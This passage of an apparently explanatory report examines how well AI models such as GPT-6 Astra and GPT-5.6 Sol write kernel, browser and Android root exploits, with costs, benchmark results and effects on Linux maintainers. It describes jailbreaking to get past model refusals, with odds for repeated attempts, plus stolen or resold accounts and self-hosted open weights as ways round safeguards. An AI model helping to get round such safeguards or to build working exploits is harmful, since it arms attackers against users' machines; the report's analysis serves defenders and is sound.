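| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard, so the labels are evidently a poor measure of difficulty for these models. Irregular assigns the labels before any model runs, based on factors such as the strength of the protections and how closely people have already examined the code, and warns that individual predictions can be wrong. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore better evidence of progress since Sol than of success against strong defences.

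The score of zero on the seven Elite challenges is also weak evidence, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

The comparison with Sol is fair because both models faced the same version of the benchmark. An earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, recorded 19 successes out of 197 for Sol, but Irregular advises against comparing results across versions because the systems and the public knowledge about them change.

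Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It didn't define "fully hardened" or say how many of the 226 challenges qualified. Its three published examples are a takeover of a database server's process, an attack on a browser's JavaScript engine and a way for a phone app to change text messages it should only be able to read. None is a root exploit against a kernel. The browser attack worked with the content sandbox switched off, so an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox in a normal browser.

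### The same model against a hardened kernel

OpenAI reported what sounds like the opposite result. In its own tests, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in an operating system "in a hardened configuration" and wrote a working local privilege-escalation exploit within 12 hours. Experts watched the test for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from giving the model ideas or steering its research.

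| | Irregular's test | OpenAI's kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Many kinds of software and devices | One operating-system kernel |
| Starting point | Varied, from an app on a phone to an incoming text message | An ordinary account |
| Information | Set separately for each challenge | Source code, compiled builds and web access |
| Agents | Irregular doesn't give a number | Up to 64 subagents |
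| Result on hardened targets | No success on "fully hardened" ones | Root within 12 hours |

Both reports can be true, because an attacker with an account can probe the kernel directly, while one who can only send a text message has far less to work with. In OpenAI's test, Astra could also search the web and divide the work among dozens of subagents, whereas Irregular ran its tests offline.

Irregular and OpenAI may also have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's "fully hardened" suggests a system with every available defence in place. OpenAI's "hardened configuration" could be anything from a distribution's normal settings to a kernel with many optional protections. OpenAI withheld the system's name and settings because some machines may still be vulnerable. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the FreeBSD objection applies here too.

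OpenAI's two accounts of the exploit also differ. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model combined several vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user to root. The system card, published two days later, describes it using only one. If one was enough, either that bug also revealed the addresses Astra needed, or the exploit didn't need any. If Astra used several, its exploit was probably closer to Mythos Preview's Linux chains.

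OpenAI's browser test better shows how much missing protections can matter. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections. When they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, it succeeded after another 12 hours. The mix-up over versions shows that even experts can believe a target is hardened when it isn't.

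One kernel exploit is a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra failed against other hardened systems. The October run makes the result easier to believe, because GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on Astra, repeatedly gained root on Linux with KASLR on. But that run used a standard distribution, which may be much easier to attack than one with every optional defence turned on.

### From Linux patches to Android phones

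*Aftershock* offers a clearer test of whether exploits carry over, because its conditions are public. An Android app can reach much less of the kernel than an ordinary Linux program can. Shehada and Qian started with every Linux vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue from January 2024 to September 2026 and narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities left |
|---|---|
| Published Linux vulnerabilities | 10,301 |
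| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt or reveal memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a suitable Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Exploited to gain root | 17 |

Simple rules did the first round of filtering. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged what each bug could do, chose an Android version to attack, and wrote the triggers and exploits. A program without a language model installed each exploit on a fresh virtual phone and checked whether it gained root and could read a secret. A separate model then reviewed the successful exploits and confirmed that all 17 used the assigned bug.

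The biggest obstacle was reaching the faulty code. Of the 114 bugs the agents couldn't trigger, permission restrictions blocked more than 60%, and kernel features that Android leaves out accounted for roughly another 20%. Better heap shaping wouldn't have helped with these.

For the bugs they could trigger, the agents still had to get past Android's other protections, which restrict what the kernel can do with user programs' memory and where its code can jump. KASLR was also on, but Shehada and Qian note that attackers can bypass it on these systems. Because the agents faced a weakened KASLR, the FreeBSD objection applies in part, but they had to overcome many more defences than Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD.

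A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. Including screening and all failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. In 16 of the 21 failed attempts, the agent reached its $1,250 spending limit. In the other five, it concluded that the bug could not be used to gain root access.

Ten of the 38 bugs already had public exploits, and the agents exploited seven of these without web access. One of the seven was GhostLock, and this time AI clearly wrote the exploit. Sol probably didn't learn Nebula's exploit in training, because Nebula published it in July 2026, when OpenAI was already running Sol on the Linux kernel.

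The three bugs that defeated the agents are informative because each attempt failed at one of the hard stages:

- For one race, the agent's exploit worked only while a debugging tool held the race window open. Without the tool, it missed the window or crashed the kernel.
- Another exploit gained root when the agent started it from a developer's command line. Turning it into an app changed the heap layout, and it stopped working.
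- For Bad Epoll, the agent's app did gain root, but it left the kernel so damaged that later system calls stalled. The agent ran out of money before it could fix this.

Races also explain most of the remaining unreliability. Of the 17 finished exploits, 15 worked in at least eight of ten trials. The other two, which both depended on a race, worked in three trials and one. Shehada and Qian asked the agents to improve five unreliable exploits. One went from four successes in ten trials to ten for less than $8, while another cost $305 and stayed at three. This is some of the best available evidence on how well models can make race-dependent exploits reliable, though it covers only a few bugs.

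Adapting a working exploit to another vulnerable kernel was cheap. The agents adapted all 17 exploits to the newest vulnerable version in the same branch of Android's kernel, at a median cost of about $12 each, and to a neighbouring branch for about $33. All 34 adapted exploits passed the independent check. Changes between such versions can break an exploit, but they evidently offer little protection against an attacker with a capable model.

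Shehada and Qian also tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded. Both failures involved the same bug, whose timing differed on the Pixel 9. The phones had their usual protections but ran older firmware without the fixes. Many owners go months without such fixes. In the eight cases where a fix reached one of these models during the study, it arrived a median of 181 days after Linux developers published it.

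## What does this change for attackers and defenders?

An attacker needs a foothold on a computer before using a privilege-escalation exploit. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, notes that OpenAI's Linux exploits start from ordinary local access. Intruders often gain such access through a website flaw that lets them run commands under the web server's restricted account. With root, they can also read other users' files, collect passwords, switch off security software and, on a cloud machine, reach other customers' containers.

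How much an attacker gains from root depends on the machine. If the web server's account can already read the customer database, a thief who wants only the database doesn't need a kernel exploit. But some systems, such as university computing clusters, shared web hosts and services that build customers' software, routinely give accounts to strangers. Attackers can get a foothold there with little or no effort, so the kernel exploit is most of the attack.

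### When expert weeks become a budget

Until recently, an attacker who wanted a new kernel exploit had to hire one of the few people who could write one, or buy one from them. OpenAI's October run brought the average cost per exploit down to about $1,280 in API credits. The attacker may not need much expertise, either. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways to run code on a system remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

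The lower price matters most for targets that were never worth an expert's time. A gang that earns a few thousand dollars from a typical victim could not spend weeks on an exploit for that victim's unusual kernel version. Attackers have also had reason to use a good exploit sparingly, since defenders may discover it and fix the bug, but losing one matters less if a replacement costs one or two thousand dollars.

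The other steps of an intrusion still limit what attackers can do. Suppose an attacker gains a foothold on five of every 100 targets and root on two of those five. An unlimited supply of perfect kernel exploits would give the attacker root on all five, but not on the other 95. The attacker also has to get the exploit onto the machine and run it without setting off an alarm. Root access helps the attacker hide, but not erase records that the machine has already sent elsewhere, and other equipment on the network may detect the transfer of a large database.

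AI is also loosening some of these limits. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, though a step count doesn't show whether a real security team would have noticed the intrusion.

### What OpenAI's Critical rating means

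OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns this level to models that can either find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. The level below, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

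A model can be very good at privilege escalation without reaching OpenAI's Critical rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, found 166 ways to gain root access on Linux in July and built the 17 Android exploits in *Aftershock*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says Sol can find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but can't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. That description now seems to understate Sol's work on kernels.

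The definition also leaves a lot to judgement, because it doesn't say how many systems are "many" or which protections make a system hardened. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, using benchmarks and expert-led tests that included the browser and kernel exploits.

A Critical rating doesn't prevent a model's public release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out the rating for Astra and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Less than a month later, OpenAI released Astra broadly with stronger safeguards and monitoring, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

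GPT-6 Cyber is under tighter control partly because OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests of its August models, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for things like exploit chains and privilege escalation, while Sol, the general model it derives from, completed 1.5%.

Customers get the Cyber models through Daybreak Red, the upper tier of OpenAI's programme for approved security workers. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors how they use the models and requires individuals to log in with a hardware security key. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks of its November launch. Anthropic and Google run similar programmes, and Google's gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on cyber work.

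An attacker without approval could steal an approved account or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's pre-release tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If every new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Real misuse is harder because building an exploit takes more than one answer. Agents in ExploitGym needed nearly 300 model calls per task, and OpenAI's monitoring can interrupt the work at any of them.

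### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. CAISI points out that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. In the tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploit development.

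The open models have been less capable than closed ones, but the gap is closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder.

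CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of Opus 4.6. If that carries over to kernels, GLM-5.2 could build many single primitives but almost no complete exploits, so it would mainly help skilled attackers. Kimi K3 was somewhat stronger, scoring 32% on Lee and Brumley's V8 benchmark compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. But it never exploited any of the 41 bugs to run its own code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so for 20 on average.

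Moonshot's next model seems to have closed much of that gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failures. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the extra training since then added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

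Moonshot says it deliberately reduced its Kimi model's ability to write exploits, a disclosure that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusual for a product launch. The reduction is a real precaution that other companies could copy, but its effect may not last, because Moonshot published the weights in November and anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on public exploits. The model's size makes this somewhat harder. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for an ordinary computer, but a criminal group could rent the servers.

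If the lag of four to seven months also holds for kernel exploitation, open models will match GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and February 2027, and GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. AISI measured the lag on a range of cyber tasks, so these dates are rough, but they suggest that restricting access to the best models gives defenders months rather than years.

### Two thousand fixes per release

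Linux developers have to use those months to work through a growing number of bugs. TechSpot reports kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman's figures for how many catalogued vulnerabilities developers fix in each release.

| Linux version | Catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per release |
|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | about 500 |
| From 7.0 | about 1,000 |
| 7.2 | more than 1,500 |
| 7.3 (possible) | more than 2,000 |

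AI tools found most of the bugs in recent releases. Many of these bugs had been there for years, so the rise in bugs found doesn't mean the kernel is getting worse. Most are minor, or sit in obsolete drivers that few machines load. Maintainers have dealt with some of the driver bugs by deleting the code, including the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old type of telephone line.

The reports still take time to read. Two years ago the kernel's security team received two or three a week, and in 2026 it has received five to ten a day. In May, Torvalds called the team's private mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

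Kroah-Hartman describes how the team has adapted in *LLMs and the kernel security process*. It now asks bug reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code and to propose an initial fix. It has started to document which kinds of attack the kernel is supposed to withstand, which should make it quicker to reject reports about anything else. It also has funding for a full-time developer.

Models can draft fixes, but Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best are wrong a quarter of the time. These errors harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker's agent runs each exploit on a test machine and discards the failures. A defender needs someone who knows the code to read every patch, because a bad one may pass its tests and then break machines around the world, or close one route to a bug and leave another open, as the first proposed fix for Fragnesia did.

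### Why a fix also helps attackers

Linux developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before most machines have it. K-REPRO showed that a model can often turn a fix into a trigger within minutes. Publishing fixes without explanation would hinder this, but it would also make it harder for companies to see which updates are urgent.

Attackers can learn about a vulnerability from public discussion before it is fixed. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's October run were previously unknown. The other 360 appear to be the 61 that already had fixes and the 299 that developers were discussing in public. An attacker with a comparable model could find those 299 by reading the mailing lists instead of searching the kernel.

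Kroah-Hartman's slides give the mean time to exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the date from which the days are counted, presumably that of the disclosure or the patch. The slides don't give a source for the figures or specify which software they cover.

A few extreme cases can pull an average like this below zero. If attackers exploit nine bugs five days after the patch and a tenth bug 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7, although the typical victim still had five days to update. AI can't be the main cause of the trend, since most of the fall came before 2025, and models could not yet write kernel exploits then. But if five days was already typical in 2024, few companies had time to test an update before installing it, and a model that can write an exploit in hours instead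 of weeks removes even those few days.

The number of fixes also makes it hard to pick out the important ones by hand. An attacker has to choose among them too, but can leave much of that work to a model, as Shehada and Qian did. An administrator who installs every kernel update doesn't have to choose, and only needs to restart the machine more often. Kroah-Hartman also advises administrators to deny untrusted users permission to configure the network. This blocks their access to a part of the kernel that many root exploits rely on, including any bugs there that nobody has reported yet.

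### Who gains in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They cite fuzzing as a precedent. People worried that fuzzers would mostly help attackers find bugs, and attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of how developers secure open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and will use models to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, they say, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

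Some of this is already happening. OpenAI reported in June that its researchers had found three exploitable bugs in Chrome's V8 engine that were fixed within days of being introduced. They also found a Firefox bug that Mozilla patched two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Several skilled teams had apparently relied on the same bug, and fixing it made their work useless, as can also happen to criminals and spies.

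The comparison with fuzzing has a weakness, because a model can also write the exploit. Defenders could use a fuzzer's results at once, while attackers still needed weeks to write an exploit. Checking new code also doesn't protect machines that never receive the fixes for old code, or that wait months for them, as many phones do.

Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, has argued that exploit writing is coming to depend more on how much computing an attacker can afford than on how many experts they employ. But in the earlier *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan told expert researchers that the machines "aren't about to replace you". Heelan had tested whether an OpenAI model could find a known flaw in a Linux file server. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs, and in 1 of 100 when it had to read about four times as much code. The runs with more code also turned up a previously unknown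 use-after-free, with about one true report for every 50 false ones.

Those results help explain why computing power might matter more for developing exploits than it did for finding bugs. Someone had to read Heelan's reports to find the true one, so more runs meant more reading. But a simple program can check whether an exploit gains root on the test machine, so an attacker can run a thousand attempts and look only at the ones that worked.

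But money can't make up for a model that is too weak. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from extra hours on ExploitGym. So Heelan's argument holds for bugs that a model is capable of exploiting, and each new model has been able to exploit more kernel bugs.

If that continues, spending will start to determine whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Large companies and governments can outspend most criminals, which supports the optimistic view. But defenders have to pay to secure the whole kernel, including patching it, while an attacker can stop after the first exploit that works.

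Kroah-Hartman tells developers to ignore "the doom marketing" and fix the bugs they find today. Like Carlini and colleagues, he compares the present with the arrival of fuzzers, and he ends his slides by predicting "a rough 18 months". Their shared expectation of a difficult transition carries some weight because an overworked maintainer, unlike an AI company, has no commercial interest in making models seem powerful.

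### What attackers have done so far

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some attackers used cheap open models and others bought illicitly resold access to closed ones, so attackers were already getting around the limits on access.

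This is reassuring about autumn 2026 but a poor guide to 2027, because attackers who rely on open models are months behind those who use the best closed ones. It also doesn't rule out kernel exploits. Attackers commonly write exploits for known Linux bugs, and a model lets them do it sooner and for less money.

Copy Fail is the closest thing to a recorded attack with an AI-built kernel exploit. If Rice is right that AI wrote most of the original exploit, attackers probably used a model's code against some victims. But security researchers had published that code, so the attackers didn't need to use a model themselves.

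It is unclear whether any attacker has used a model to build a new kernel exploit for a real intrusion. Victims would find it hard to tell, because a finished exploit doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, and an intruder with root can delete it. AI companies could look for such work in their logs, but those logs don't cover models that attackers run on their own servers.
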